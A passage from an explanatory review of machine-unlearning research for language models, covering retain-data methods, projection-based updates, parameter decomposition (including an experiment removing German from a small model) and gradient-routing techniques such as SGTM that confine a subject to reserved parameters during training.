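The gain is also easily lost. A rotation of 30 degrees removed more than half of it, and so did a push one third stronger. The stronger push lowered WMDP accuracy only from 30.6 to 28.1 per cent, but it cut the mixed-question score from 44.6 to 32.6, not far above RMU's.

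Plain NPO, which is missing from the main comparison, is a stronger competitor than RMU on this test. It scored 45.3 per cent on the mixed questions with WMDP accuracy at 29.9, although its ordinary MMLU score was about two points lower than that of RA². Adding the anchors to NPO raised its mixed-question score to 49.1 and its ordinary MMLU score from 54.2 to 57.3. The anchors helped gradient ascent even more, raising its mixed-question score from 25.7 to 44.5. They may be more useful when added to other methods than on their own.

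Considerable damage remains in every version. On Zephyr, RA² scored almost 14 points below the original model on mixed questions. On Qwen3-8B, it scored 50.6 per cent, better than RMU's 44.5 but 22 points below the original. Ling and colleagues tested no model larger than eight billion parameters.

### Removing shared directions from the update

Sondej and Yang object to repairing damage with retain data and would rather avoid causing the damage. A finished model's weights are the product of very long training, and in their experience the weights are easy to break but take prohibitively long to restore.

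Their method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations or CIR, relies on how a weight update comes about. For a single token, the update to a weight matrix is the product of two lists of numbers: the activation *a* that enters the layer, and the gradient *g* that comes back from its output. The overlap between the updates for two sentences is then

(*a*₁ · *a*₂) × (*g*₁ · *g*₂)

The activations for "Paris" and "Madrid" are similar at the point where the answer should come, because most of what they encode is not about France or Spain. If the method removes the common part before multiplying the two lists, little overlap remains.

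A small experiment with capital cities supports this. Sondej and Yang tried to make a model forget that Paris is the capital of France without forgetting that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They used the damage to a third fact, that Rome is the capital of Italy, to guess which parts of the update would harm other capitals. When they filtered out single weights, the damage to the Madrid fact was still 33 per cent of the intended effect on a reworded version of the Paris fact. When they filtered out whole rows and columns, which correspond to single numbers in *a* and *g*, the damage fell to 5 per cent.

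CIR refines this further, since each number in an activation takes part in encoding many things at once. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a collection of vectors varies most. The steps are:

- Run the forget texts through the model and store the activations and gradients at each MLP, the part of a layer thought to hold most factual knowledge.
- Compute the mean of each collection and its principal components: 24 for the activations and 36 for the gradients.
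- Subtract from each new activation and gradient whatever lies along the mean and those components.
- Multiply what is left to get the update, and recompute the components after each pass through the data.

Subtracting a direction *c* of length 1 from a vector *v* means replacing *v* with *v* − (*v* · *c*)*c*. Using anywhere from 12 to 48 components worked about equally well. The loss that produces the gradients pushes each MLP's output away from its original value until the two no longer point in a similar direction.

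In their main experiment, Sondej and Yang used Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters and removed facts tested by 144 biology and 203 cybersecurity questions from WMDP. They stopped training when the loss on WikiText had risen by 0.1 per cent, a limit they set in advance, and compared how much each method removed within it. Under this limit, GradDiff and Circuit Breakers (a method that disrupts activations on harmful text) lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. Even when allowed to raise the loss by 3 per cent, both methods removed less than CIR, as measured after an attempt to retrain the knowledge.

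A small rise on WikiText shows that the model still handles general text, but it is little evidence about neighbouring skills. The capital-city experiment tests a neighbouring skill, but it uses only a handful of sentences and the cruder filter. Testing CIR on something like SUITE's nearest tiers would be more convincing.

CIR is probably better suited to removing a list of separate facts than a language such as German. It computes the common directions from the forget set itself, so it preserves what the forget texts share and removes what is particular to each. If the target were German, the forget texts would share German grammar and vocabulary, which CIR would presumably preserve.

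Projection can also serve the opposite purpose. *ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rewrites a layer so that its output on a forget prompt has no component along its original output, and steers that output towards a neutral signal such as the end of the text. The change applies to every input, so a neighbour that depends on one of the erased directions loses it too. The loss is small when only a few facts are erased, because erasing ten facts removes at most ten directions out of several thousand. The paper limits this form of the method to small forget sets and uses gradient training for larger ones.

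### Old and new names for the same function

Replacing outdated functions in code is a practical case of separating two very similar capabilities. Software libraries provide named functions for other programs to use, known as APIs (application programming interfaces). Library developers regularly replace old APIs with new ones. The Python library PyTorch, for example, now recommends `torch.linalg.norm` in place of `torch.norm`. Years of public code contain both names, so a model trained on that code may suggest the old one. The model's developer wants it to forget the old name, keep the new one and otherwise write code as before.

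Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, built a test from 145 such replacements in eight Python libraries. They gave each model real code to complete, sampled five completions, and kept a case only if the model used the old function. This left 3,043 cases for Qwen2.5-Coder, 2,117 for StarCoder2 and 2,586 for DeepSeek-Coder, all small models with at most three billion parameters. Each case also has five pieces of unrelated code on which the model should behave as before.

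The test covers capabilities that are more or less closely related to using the old function. Using the new function is the closest. Other functions that the original model sometimes wrote in the same place are the next closest. In one example, two of five completions used the old or new `norm` function and the other three measured distance in some other way. Unrelated functions and general coding ability are the furthest away. The model does not have to switch to the official replacement, since other code may work as well.

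Of the eight methods Liu and colleagues compared, GradDiff gave the best balance. It suppressed the old functions strongly, and it preserved the new ones, the alternatives and unrelated code better than other methods with equally strong suppression. Gradient ascent, fine-tuning on random labels and a simplified form of NPO also suppressed the old functions but did more damage to the other code. NPO itself and a related preference method preserved more of that code but suppressed the old functions less. GradDiff is gradient ascent with a retain loss added, so its advantage over gradient ascent suggests that retain data can protect even neighbours this close.

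Functions that a library retired after the model's training data ended were much harder to remove than those retired earlier. Perhaps the model had seen too little code using the replacement, so the old function was still its main way of doing the task. SciPy functions were also generally harder to remove than TensorFlow functions. These results cover what the models write, not whether they still know the old functions, but that is enough for someone who wants up-to-date code.

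### Neighbours that nobody listed

SUITE can partly test whether a retain set protects knowledge it doesn't include, because tiers 11 to 15 appear in the evaluation but never in training. After Peleg and colleagues removed all four topics from Llama with JensUn++, accuracy on these tiers fell by 2.6 points, from 57.2 to 54.6 per cent. On tiers 1 to 10, where half the questions had been in training, it fell by 2.4 points. The model therefore kept knowledge from the tiers left out of training about as well as knowledge from the tiers represented in it.

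How much performance drops on the unlisted tiers depends on the method and the model. GradDiff lost 5.3 points on the listed tiers (1 to 10) and 10.2 on the unlisted ones, and NPO lost nearly 12 on both. On Ministral, JensUn++ lost 3.5 points on the listed tiers and 5.8 on the unlisted ones. A training loss that holds the model to its original predictions seems to protect more than the examples it uses, but not equally well in every case.

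The unlisted tiers are also the most distant ones, where damage is least likely. The earlier training data allowed a harder test of the objection because it left out the nearest tier. With that data, JensUn++ answered none of the shuttle questions, down from 44 per cent. When half of the shuttle questions were included in training, it answered 36 per cent of the other half. Training on the listed neighbours seems to protect topics further from the target than they are, but not topics closer to it.

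This still makes a retain set easier to assemble, since the nearest neighbours are a far smaller group than everything the model knows. When Peleg and colleagues left out the general-knowledge questions, the retain score after removing the Challenger disaster was 50.0 instead of 50.5. Leaving out the questions that reuse the topic's words gave 49.5, perhaps because the shuttle questions already contain the word "Challenger". Similarly, when Ling and colleagues cut RA²'s 500 retain texts to 25 and repeated those more often, the ordinary MMLU score barely changed and the mixed-question score rose. However, they do not give WMDP accuracy for these runs, so the model may have forgotten less of what it was meant to forget.

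For hazardous subjects, the most closely related topics are the hardest to include safely in the retain set. In the Challenger case, a developer can check that no retain question gives away any of the 25 facts. Virology has no such list, and Li and colleagues found that training on text close to the forget set tended to restore what they had removed. Something similar happened in one of Sondej and Yang's runs with Circuit Breakers, which targeted cybersecurity and used computer science as the retain set. Partway through, the accuracy it had removed abruptly came back, apparently because the retain loss had begun to reverse the removal.

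## Editing the model's own components: parameter decomposition

Retain data would matter less if a trained model already implemented the target skill in components used only for that skill. The developer could ablate or weaken those components and leave neighbouring skills intact, without having to list those skills or train on text that might bring the target back. This works only if such components exist and researchers can find them.

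### Parts inside a finished model

A language model needs very little of the information in its weights to predict any one token. It doesn't use the capital of France to complete a line of Python, so removing that fact from the weights at that moment should not change the prediction. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to split the weights of a small model into about 10,000 simple parts. The model needed an average of 205 of them at each token, or about 2 per cent.

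These parts might be artifacts of the method. To check, the researchers ran it with room for half, one, two and four times as many parts. The number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. Transcoders, an older method that trains simple functions to imitate a model's layers, filled nearly all the room they had. The number of parts therefore seems to depend more on the model than on the method's settings.

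Some researchers think a model's neurons are already the right parts. A neuron is a unit in an MLP that adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's activations, scaled by how strongly it fires. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most neurons, even in very large models. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that short descriptions can capture what neurons do.

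But a part that people can understand may still serve several subjects. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that adds the word "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when the question is who wrote the fourth Gospel. Ablating it to remove one fact could therefore weaken the other. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

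*Memorization Sinks* (2025) gives a broader reason for doubt. In a controlled experiment, models memorised repeated passages of natural text using the same components they used for language in general, which made the passages hard to remove without harming general performance.

### How VPD splits the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues call their method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It rewrites each weight matrix *W* as a sum:

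*W* = *U*₁*V*₁ᵀ + *U*₂*V*₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each *U* and *V* is a vector, and each product *UV*ᵀ is a subcomponent, a rank-1 matrix like the one a rank-1 LoRA adds. When an activation *x* enters the weight matrix, the subcomponent contributes (*V* · *x*)*U*, which is the direction *U* scaled by how far *x* points along *V*. The remainder Δ is the part of the weight matrix that the subcomponents don't account for, and training keeps it small.

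VPD then gives every subcomponent a mask *m*, a number between 0 and 1 that scales it:

*W*′ = *m*₁*U*₁*V*₁ᵀ + *m*₂*U*₂*V*₂ᵀ + … + *m*_Δ Δ

A mask of 1 leaves the subcomponent unchanged and a mask of 0 ablates it. A second neural network estimates the *causal importance* of each subcomponent at each token, from 0 if the output doesn't depend on it to 1 if the model needs all of it. The mask can take any value from the causal importance up to 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 is therefore kept whole, while one with an importance of 0 can be kept, scaled down or ablated. The remainder always has an importance of 0.

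VPD trains the subcomponents and the importance network together. The training loss penalises:

- any difference between the outputs of the masked model and the original, measured by KL divergence;
- the total causal importance at each token, so that as few subcomponents as possible count as necessary;
- subcomponents that are necessary on many tokens, which encourages the method to split up any that do two unrelated jobs;
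- the size of the remainder.

The result depends on the masks used in training. Suppose one subcomponent makes "Paris" more likely and another makes it less likely by the same amount. Ablating both changes nothing, so a method that only ablates all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents together could miss that ablating just one of these would change the answer. VPD therefore aims to keep the output the same under every permitted combination of masks. There are far too many combinations to test, so it uses random ones and also runs an adversarial search, using gradient ascent to find the masks that change the output most.

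Editing a model usually means changing a few parts and leaving the rest alone. Ablating everything together doesn't test this case. If a German subcomponent has no causal importance on French text, turning it down should not change the model's French.

VPD followed two earlier methods. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which was impractical for language models because each component took as much memory as the whole model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced SPD, a more efficient method that uses rank-one subcomponents but tests them only with random masks.

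The decomposition of the small model is good but not exact. The original model's loss on held-out text was 2.71 nats per token. The loss rose to 2.72 when the researchers removed the remainder, and to 2.94 when they kept only the subcomponents with some causal importance at each token. A long enough adversarial search still finds weaknesses. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25.3 after 160 steps, compared with 67.2 when every weight matrix is ablated.

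Even so, single subcomponents can have clear and predictable effects. The model predicts "her" after "The princess lost", but ablating one subcomponent changes its top prediction to "his". The researchers also rewired a subcomponent that detects emoticon eyes, so that the model gave every emoticon a shocked mouth. Goodfire reports that this edit had side effects about as small as those of fine-tuning, although fine-tuning did somewhat better.

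### Removing German with one number

In August 2026, a Goodfire researcher used the same model and decomposition to try to remove German, which seemed to be the model's strongest foreign language. The model has 67 million parameters in four layers. Its vocabulary has 50,277 tokens, so predicting at chance gives a loss of about 10.83 nats.

The fine-tuning raised the loss on German up to that ceiling and penalised any change in the model's predictions on English. Both kinds of text came from the proceedings of the European Parliament. The researcher varied the amount of German from 2 to 2,048 tokens, put no limit on the English, and repeated each setting nine times with different German text. The researcher measured damage to English on held-out text from the Pile, the general collection that supplied the model's training data, and aimed to keep that damage below about 0.1 nats.

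Fine-tuning changed only the masks. Each mask started at 1 and could rise or fall, even below zero. Fine-tuning could therefore amplify, suppress or reverse the model's existing parts, but not add new ones.

The researcher rescaled the sixteen subcomponents ranked most relevant to German. When German text was scarce, this reduced the model's performance on German to chance with less damage to English than a rank-1 LoRA caused. With more German text, the LoRA matched and then outperformed rescaling. Both methods often ruined the model's French, Spanish and Italian.

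Part of this damage came from a mistake in the setup. The researcher had meant to protect everything except German, but had told the AI agent running the experiment to preserve English, so the agent collected only English retain data.

A language model had also labeled each subcomponent, based on examples of text that activated it. Thirteen of the sixteen labels described foreign or non-English text in general. One mentioned German together with Swedish and Finnish, and only one mentioned German alone. The researcher kept the subcomponent with the German-only label, dropped the other fifteen, and trained a single number, the mask of the remaining subcomponent. That subcomponent is in the last layer's attention, which moves information between tokens.

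The table compares this with three kinds of LoRA. The third column shows how much German text is needed to reduce performance on German to chance with less than 0.10 nats of damage to English. The last column describes the results after training on 2,048 German tokens.

| What the fine-tuning changed | Trainable numbers | German tokens needed | French and Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| One subcomponent, with its sign reversed | 1 | about 4 | almost unchanged |
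| Rank-1 LoRA on all 24 matrices | about 55,000 | 32 | often ruined |
| Rank-4 LoRA on all 24 matrices | about 221,000 | 32 | less damage than with rank 1, but still considerable |
| Rank-1 LoRA on the German subcomponent's matrix | 1,536 | fewer than the other LoRAs, more than the single number | badly damaged |

The first row covers only runs where the mask became negative. In other runs the mask grew very large, which also brought German performance close to chance but did more damage elsewhere.

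### Why French and Spanish survived

Changing a mask from 1 to *m* changes the output of its matrix by

(*m* − 1)(*V* · *x*)*U*

The size of this change depends on *V* · *x*, how far the current activation points along the direction the subcomponent reads. If French text produces activations with almost nothing in that direction, the edit has almost no effect on French. The retain set doesn't need to include French text, because the fine-tuning cannot change *V*. Very large masks probably did more harm because they multiply even a slight overlap with other text by a large number.

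A LoRA's directions are learned in training. If training protects only English, the LoRA can lower performance on German through anything that is inactive on English, including structure that all the foreign languages share. The thirteen general labels suggest that this model has plenty of such structure. The sixteen-subcomponent edit did the same kind of damage because it included those shared parts.

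The LoRA confined to a single matrix supports this explanation. It changed the same matrix as the German subcomponent, with only 1,536 trainable numbers, but still badly damaged French, Spanish and Italian. The direction within the matrix therefore mattered, as well as the choice of matrix. Whether knowing where a model stores knowledge improves unlearning in general is still disputed. Shilov and colleagues arranged during training for Spanish to be separable from the rest of a bilingual model, whereas here German was already separable from two of its neighbours in a model not trained for that purpose.

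Italian was the exception, since the single-number edit damaged it noticeably. The researcher suspected the label was wrong and asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to investigate. Claude concluded that the subcomponent was not purely German, and a brief look at some examples seemed to confirm this.

The labels were therefore useful but unreliable. They helped the researcher find fifteen subcomponents to leave out, which preserved French and Spanish, but "German" was an incomplete description of the one that remained. Bushnaq and colleagues had already found faulty labels in the same decomposition, including some that omitted a subcomponent's response to a token's position near the start of a text. They also saw signs that some subcomponents have two unrelated functions, depending on whether *V* · *x* is positive or negative. A developer who chooses subcomponents by their labels still has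 to measure the damage to each closely related capability.

Nobody has established why some closely related capabilities survived. The model's ability with computer code survived both the LoRA and the sixteen-subcomponent edit, although the retain data contained no code. One of the researcher's guesses is that the original model sometimes predicts code after English text, so preserving its predictions on English also protects some of its ability with code.

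### What the German result leaves open

The comparison of 4 tokens with 32 unfairly favors the single-number edit, as the researcher acknowledges, because the decomposition had already processed German text and the labels relied on examples of it. The LoRAs didn't have this advantage. A fair count would include the German text and computing power used for the decomposition, although a developer could reuse one decomposition for many edits.

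The experiment was also an exploratory hackathon project. The researcher chose the single subcomponent after the sixteen-subcomponent edit had damaged other languages, so the survival of French and Spanish was not a prediction made in advance. The result needs repeating with other languages and models. The model is thousands of times smaller than today's largest and struggles to write coherent text in any language. In the post that announced VPD, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers judged the approach more or less ready for models that people care about, but the German result comes from only this small model.

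The researcher did not compare VPD, which splits a model's weights, with a sparse autoencoder, which splits its activations into features. An autoencoder would also have processed plenty of German and could supply labelled features. A reader asked about this and expected VPD to do better, but the researcher replied that testing it would not be easy. Autoencoder features are directions in the activations, so there is no obvious equivalent of rescaling a piece of the weights. Without that test, it's hard to tell how much of the precision comes from decomposing weights and how much from having any labelled parts to choose from.

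The researcher reported no recovery test. German would probably come back easily, because the edit changed one number and left in place the rest of what the model had learned about German. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

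A loss of 10.83 nats doesn't show that the model has forgotten German either. A model that had never seen German could probably do better than chance by predicting punctuation and repeating names from earlier in the text. The edited model does so badly because the reversed subcomponent pushes its predictions the wrong way. The experiment also measured only how well the model predicts German, not whether it still understands it. In the earlier experiment on Gemma 3, suppressing one French feature stopped the model from writing French but not from understanding it.

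### Decomposing only the parts that the target uses

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute, and most of the resulting parts are unrelated to the target. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) therefore decomposes only what the model uses on chosen text. Everything else goes into the remainder Δ, which can now be large.

The method trains on target text and general text together. On target text, it ablates Δ in ways meant to disturb the output, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the model's behaviour without it. On general text, Δ stays fully on. The penalty on causal importance applies to both kinds of text, so a part needed only for general text moves into Δ. It also discourages interference from the remaining subcomponents on general text.

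One of their tests separated two very similar pieces of knowledge. Python programmers usually load the libraries NumPy and pandas with `import numpy as np` and `import pandas as pd`. The researchers used these lines without their last words as the target text, in a twelve-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its vocabulary tables. They found 248 subcomponents, of which some affected only the NumPy line, some only the pandas line, and some both. Those that affected both included some that the model uses at the beginning of every line of text.

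Ablating the specific subcomponents left the model unable to finish either line. On other text, the KL divergence from the original model stayed below 0.01. When the model was decomposed using the two target lines alone, every subcomponent found had heavy side effects. Two lines of code use only a few directions in the activations, so this decomposition left the subcomponents' effects in other directions undetermined.

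They also swapped the two completions by exchanging the directions that two pairs of subcomponents write, while keeping the directions each one reads. The model then completed `import numpy as` with `pd` and `import pandas as` with `np`. Its predictions hardly changed in most other places, including unrelated contexts where it already predicted `np` or `pd`. The edit was therefore very precise, but it changed only how the model completes these two import statements. Vigouroux and Sharkey describe such short memorised sequences as a relatively easy target, and expect knowledge about the world to be harder to remove.

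A broader skill was harder to separate. In the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed, the researchers looked for every subcomponent involved in CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. They found 1,638, which together used about 7 per cent of the full decomposition's computation. A model made of only these subcomponents still predicted CSS fairly well but failed at English and other programming languages.

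Removing CSS was harder than extracting it, because many of the 1,638 subcomponents are also used for other text and ablating them all would have caused wide damage. The researchers looked for subcomponents that were often active on CSS and rarely on anything else. They found some with narrow roles, such as one that responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Ablating such subcomponents made the model worse at CSS without changing its performance on other languages. The published examples ablate one subcomponent at a time, so they do not show how much CSS ability would remain after ablating all the CSS-specific ones.

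Backup mechanisms could be a problem for all these methods. If two parts of a model can each supply the same answer, a decomposition that keeps as few parts as possible may capture one and leave the other in the remainder. Ablating the captured part would then leave the knowledge in place. Vigouroux and Sharkey deliberately built a backup into a toy model and found that their method missed many of the redundant parts. A rough check showed no sign of this problem for NumPy and pandas, but some sign of it for CSS. They did not report a recovery test for either.

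### Removing the weights that few texts share

Another way to divide the weights is by how widely the model uses them. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They wanted to stop OLMo-2, an open model with seven billion parameters, from reciting passages of its training data, without having to list the passages.

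The method relies on the curvature of the loss, which is high in a given direction if small changes to the weights in that direction raise the loss a lot. A memorised passage depends on precise weights, so the loss on that passage is sharply curved in some directions. Those directions differ from passage to passage, so the loss averaged over millions of tokens is almost flat along them, while it remains curved in directions that many texts share.

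To estimate this average, the researchers collected activations and gradients for each weight matrix, the same two ingredients that Sondej and Yang's CIR uses. Principal directions *v*_*j* of the activations and *u*_*i* of the gradients divide the matrix into rank-one pieces:

*W* = Σ *c*_*ij* *u*_*i* *v*_*j*ᵀ, where *c*_*ij* = *u*_*i*ᵀ*W**v*_*j*

The curvature of each piece is approximately λ_*i* × μ_*j*, where λ_*i* is the average squared size of the gradients along *u*_*i* and μ_*j* is the average squared size of the activations along *v*_*j*. The researchers kept the highest-curvature pieces that together made up 60 per cent of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. They did this to two MLP matrices in each of three late layers.

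The edit reduced the model's exact recitation of a set of memorised training passages from 99.9 per cent to 3.4 per cent. On a separate set of famous quotations, recitation fell to 16.1 per cent, whereas a rival method trained on examples of memorised passages reduced recitation of the quotations only to 60 per cent. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at ordinary text, raising its loss by about 0.18 nats per token.

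The damage to other abilities was uneven. The table shows how much of the original accuracy remained across several tests of each kind.

| Ability | Accuracy kept, per cent of the original |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Answering from a text supplied with the question | 93–99 |
| Recalling facts from memory | 74–86 |
| Maths that relies on arithmetic | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16 |

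The edit also made the model worse at arithmetic, which it was not meant to target. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. On a harder version of MMLU, its maths score fell from 23.4 to 15.8 per cent, while its computer science score stayed at about 26 per cent. The model mostly retained facts about common relationships, such as a country's largest city, but its accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78 per cent of its original level.

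Subjects that people see as related may therefore not be close together inside the model. Arithmetic and recitation look unrelated, but both appear to depend on directions that few other texts use. Merullo and colleagues do not know whether the model memorised its sums or calculates them with precise machinery that only arithmetic needs. In either case, the edit removes whatever is rarely used, so it can't target a particular subject such as German or virology. The researchers don't claim to have fully removed the memorised passages, and expect that some would resurface after further training.

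## Confining a subject to reserved parameters during training

Removing a subject from a finished model depends on how well training happened to separate that subject from others. The German subcomponent could be removed with fairly little effect on other text, but many of the subcomponents that the same model used for CSS had other uses too. Ordinary training does not reward separating subjects, because the loss depends only on the model's predictions, not on where it stores knowledge. A developer who knows in advance which subject must be removable may find it easier to choose where the model stores it than to search for it later.

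### Choosing where the model learns

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to make this choice. Their method masks gradients during training, with a different mask for different text. If *a* is the output of some part of the network, they replace it with

*m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × stop(*a*)

where stop(*a*) has the same value as *a* but lets no gradient through. The sum equals *a* whatever the mask *m* is, so the model's prediction doesn't change. If *m* is 1, training proceeds as usual. If *m* is 0, no gradient flows back through that part, and the weights that feed it learn nothing through it from this piece of text.

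In a small experiment with handwritten digits, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress each image into 32 numbers and then reconstruct the image from them. When they left half of the digits out of training, the network could still encode those digits accurately. They then trained on all ten digits instead, routed 0–4 to one half of the encoding and 5–9 to the other, and added a penalty that kept the encodings sparse. A separate decoder trained on only the second half of the encoding reconstructed 5–9 but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

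In their main language experiment, the researchers trained a 28-million-parameter model on simple children's stories. They targeted every story that mentions a forest, a tree or a woodland, about a fifth of the total. They added extra neurons to some layers, routed words from the forest stories to those neurons during training, and deleted the neurons afterwards. Fine-tuning the model very briefly on the other stories repaired some of the damage from the deletion.

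When every forest story had a label, leaving those stories out of training gave the most durable removal. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did. The forum post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* reports that, with half of the forest stories labelled, loss on forest stories rose by about 0.5 nats with routing and 0.3 with filtering. Routing also raised the loss on other stories, and the increase was larger when the researchers routed more text.

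They also tried virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters, routing just 20 words and word pieces such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine". Deleting the reserved neurons initially raised the loss by 1.69 nats on WMDP's biology texts and by 1.94 on general web text. After 32 steps of fine-tuning on web text and a brief retraining on two virology texts, the loss was still 0.18 nats higher on the biology texts but only 0.03 higher on web text. Excluding the 20 routed words from the calculation hardly reduced the gap on virology, so the effect extended beyond those words. However, the fine-tuning used much more varied text than the virology retraining, which favours the method. The experiment also didn't measure ordinary biology separately, and words like "gene" and "cell" belong to ordinary biology as much as to virology.

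### How SGTM treats each kind of text

Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM, is Shilov and colleagues' stricter version of gradient routing. Before training starts, it reserves a small part of every layer for the target: one of 32 attention heads and 64 of the MLP's units. The MLP has 2,048 units per layer in the bilingual model and 4,096 in the Wikipedia model, so the reserved share is about 3 or 1.6 per cent. Leaving out constant terms, the MLP's output is then a sum of two parts:

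output = *W*₂ᶠ σ(*W*₁ᶠ *x*) + *W*₂ʳ σ(*W*₁ʳ *x*)

Here *x* is the input, σ is a fixed nonlinear function, f marks the reserved weights and r marks the general ones. SGTM divides the attention weights the same way.

The developer sorts the training text into three groups: text that a classifier confidently assigns to the target subject, text that is certainly outside it, and unlabelled text. The unlabelled group contains everything else, including any target text the classifier missed.

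| Text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target | Normal | Gradients of general weights set to zero | Reserved only |
| Labelled as text to keep | Reserved weights set to zero | Normal | General only |
| Unlabelled | Normal | Normal | All |

During training, the model uses all its weights to predict the text of a labelled biology article, but training updates only the reserved weights. For an article labelled as safe, it predicts the text using only the general weights. This prepares the model for the final step, in which the developer ablates the reserved weights.

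SGTM differs from the original method mainly in what it masks. Cloud and colleagues masked the gradients of activations, which interrupts the gradient on its way back through the network and so also alters the updates to earlier layers. Target text could still change *W*₂ʳ, because the update to that matrix is the product of the activation entering it and the gradient arriving at its output, and neither depends on the gradient that the mask blocks. SGTM computes every gradient normally and discards those of the general weights just before the update.

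### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

The first test used 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories, in English and in AI-translated Spanish. Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on one pass through them, with Spanish as the capability to remove. They labelled a quarter of the English stories as text to keep and left the rest unlabelled. To imitate an imperfect classifier, they moved a chosen share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled group. In the filtering runs used for comparison, those missed stories stayed in the training data.

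As with German in the single-number edit, a high loss on Spanish does not necessarily mean the knowledge is gone, because ablation can push the probabilities of Spanish words far below chance. The researchers therefore trained one small correction for each token in the vocabulary before measuring the loss. These corrections repair such distortions where they can without harming English, so the remaining loss is better evidence of missing knowledge.

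SGTM left the model worse at Spanish than filtering did at every error rate above zero. With only 1 per cent of the Spanish stories missed, the SGTM model's Spanish loss was almost as high as that of a model trained on no Spanish. But its English was somewhat worse too, about as good as the filtered model's had been 80 per cent of the way through training. In a wider comparison of classifiers, filtering removed as much Spanish as SGTM only if the classifier caught every Spanish story. SGTM's advantage was greatest when the classifier caught between 40 and 80 per cent of them.

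*Leakage* measures how much the surviving part of the model learned from the stories that the classifier missed. To calibrate it, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on all the English text plus increasing amounts of Spanish and recorded each one's Spanish loss. They could then convert any Spanish loss into the number of Spanish tokens that would produce it in ordinary training. In one SGTM run, a fifth of the Spanish text was unlabelled, or 144 million tokens. After ablation, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens:

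leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

The rest of the model thus learned less than a hundredth of what an ordinary model would have learned from the missed text. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model learns from a missed story in the usual way.

Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 for this model when up to 40 per cent of the Spanish text went unlabelled. At every error rate, it was higher in smaller models, the smallest of which had 8 million parameters. That trend is encouraging, but the models span only a factor of eight in size, and the larger ones also saw more text. The exact figures are also uncertain. The researchers left out the per-token correction here, which may make the ablated model seem worse at Spanish than it is. But labelled Spanish stories could still change the table of word representations, which ablation leaves in place, so they may account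 for some of the Spanish ability measured.

### Absorption

It is not obvious why missed stories should do so little harm, since SGTM lets unlabelled text change every weight. Cloud and colleagues explain it by *absorption*, which works in three steps:

- Labelled target text builds useful machinery in the reserved weights, for example for Spanish grammar.
- On unlabelled Spanish text, this machinery is switched on and already predicts much of what comes next.
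- The remaining error is smaller, so the general weights have less reason to develop the same machinery again.

Cloud and colleagues found an early sign of this when they routed a single word. They trained a model with 303 million parameters and confined what it learned when predicting "California" to one number in its internal activations. Afterwards, the words most closely aligned with that number included "California" as well as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed.

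The account also predicts that absorption will fail if the parameters reserved for the target don't run on unlabelled target text. This happens in DEMix, an older design in which each layer has one module for target text and another for everything else, and only one of them runs at a time. An unlabelled forest story goes through the general module, so that module has to learn about forests. In Cloud and colleagues' experiment, DEMix removed nothing unless every forest story had a label.

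Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in the gradients. They took a bilingual model trained with correct labels, turned off all masking, and measured how strongly each test story would change the two sets of weights. Because the sets differ in size, they divided the norm of each set's gradient by the norm of its weights to get the relative gradient norm, |∇θ| / |θ|. Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the reserved weights than in the general ones, and English stories did the reverse. The reserved weights also received far stronger updates from Spanish than from English.

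The results for the general weights fit the account less well. Spanish stories updated these weights almost as strongly as English ones did, even though very little Spanish leaked into them. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates also matters, but they measured only their size. They also examined a finished model, so the gradients indicate where it would learn further Spanish text, not how the separation arose. The evidence is stronger for the outcome than for the mechanism. Roland and colleagues credit absorption for a similar advantage over filtering, but they have not tested that explanation directly either.

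For absorption to work, the reserved part must also be large enough to hold the target knowledge. Otherwise, as the forum post points out, training still favours storing some of that knowledge elsewhere. One reader of the post raised a different worry, that gradients flowing back through the reserved weights would teach the same knowledge to earlier layers. SGTM prevents this for labelled text but not for unlabelled text, and the leakage figures include any knowledge that earlier layers learn this way.

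### Biology and the subjects next to it

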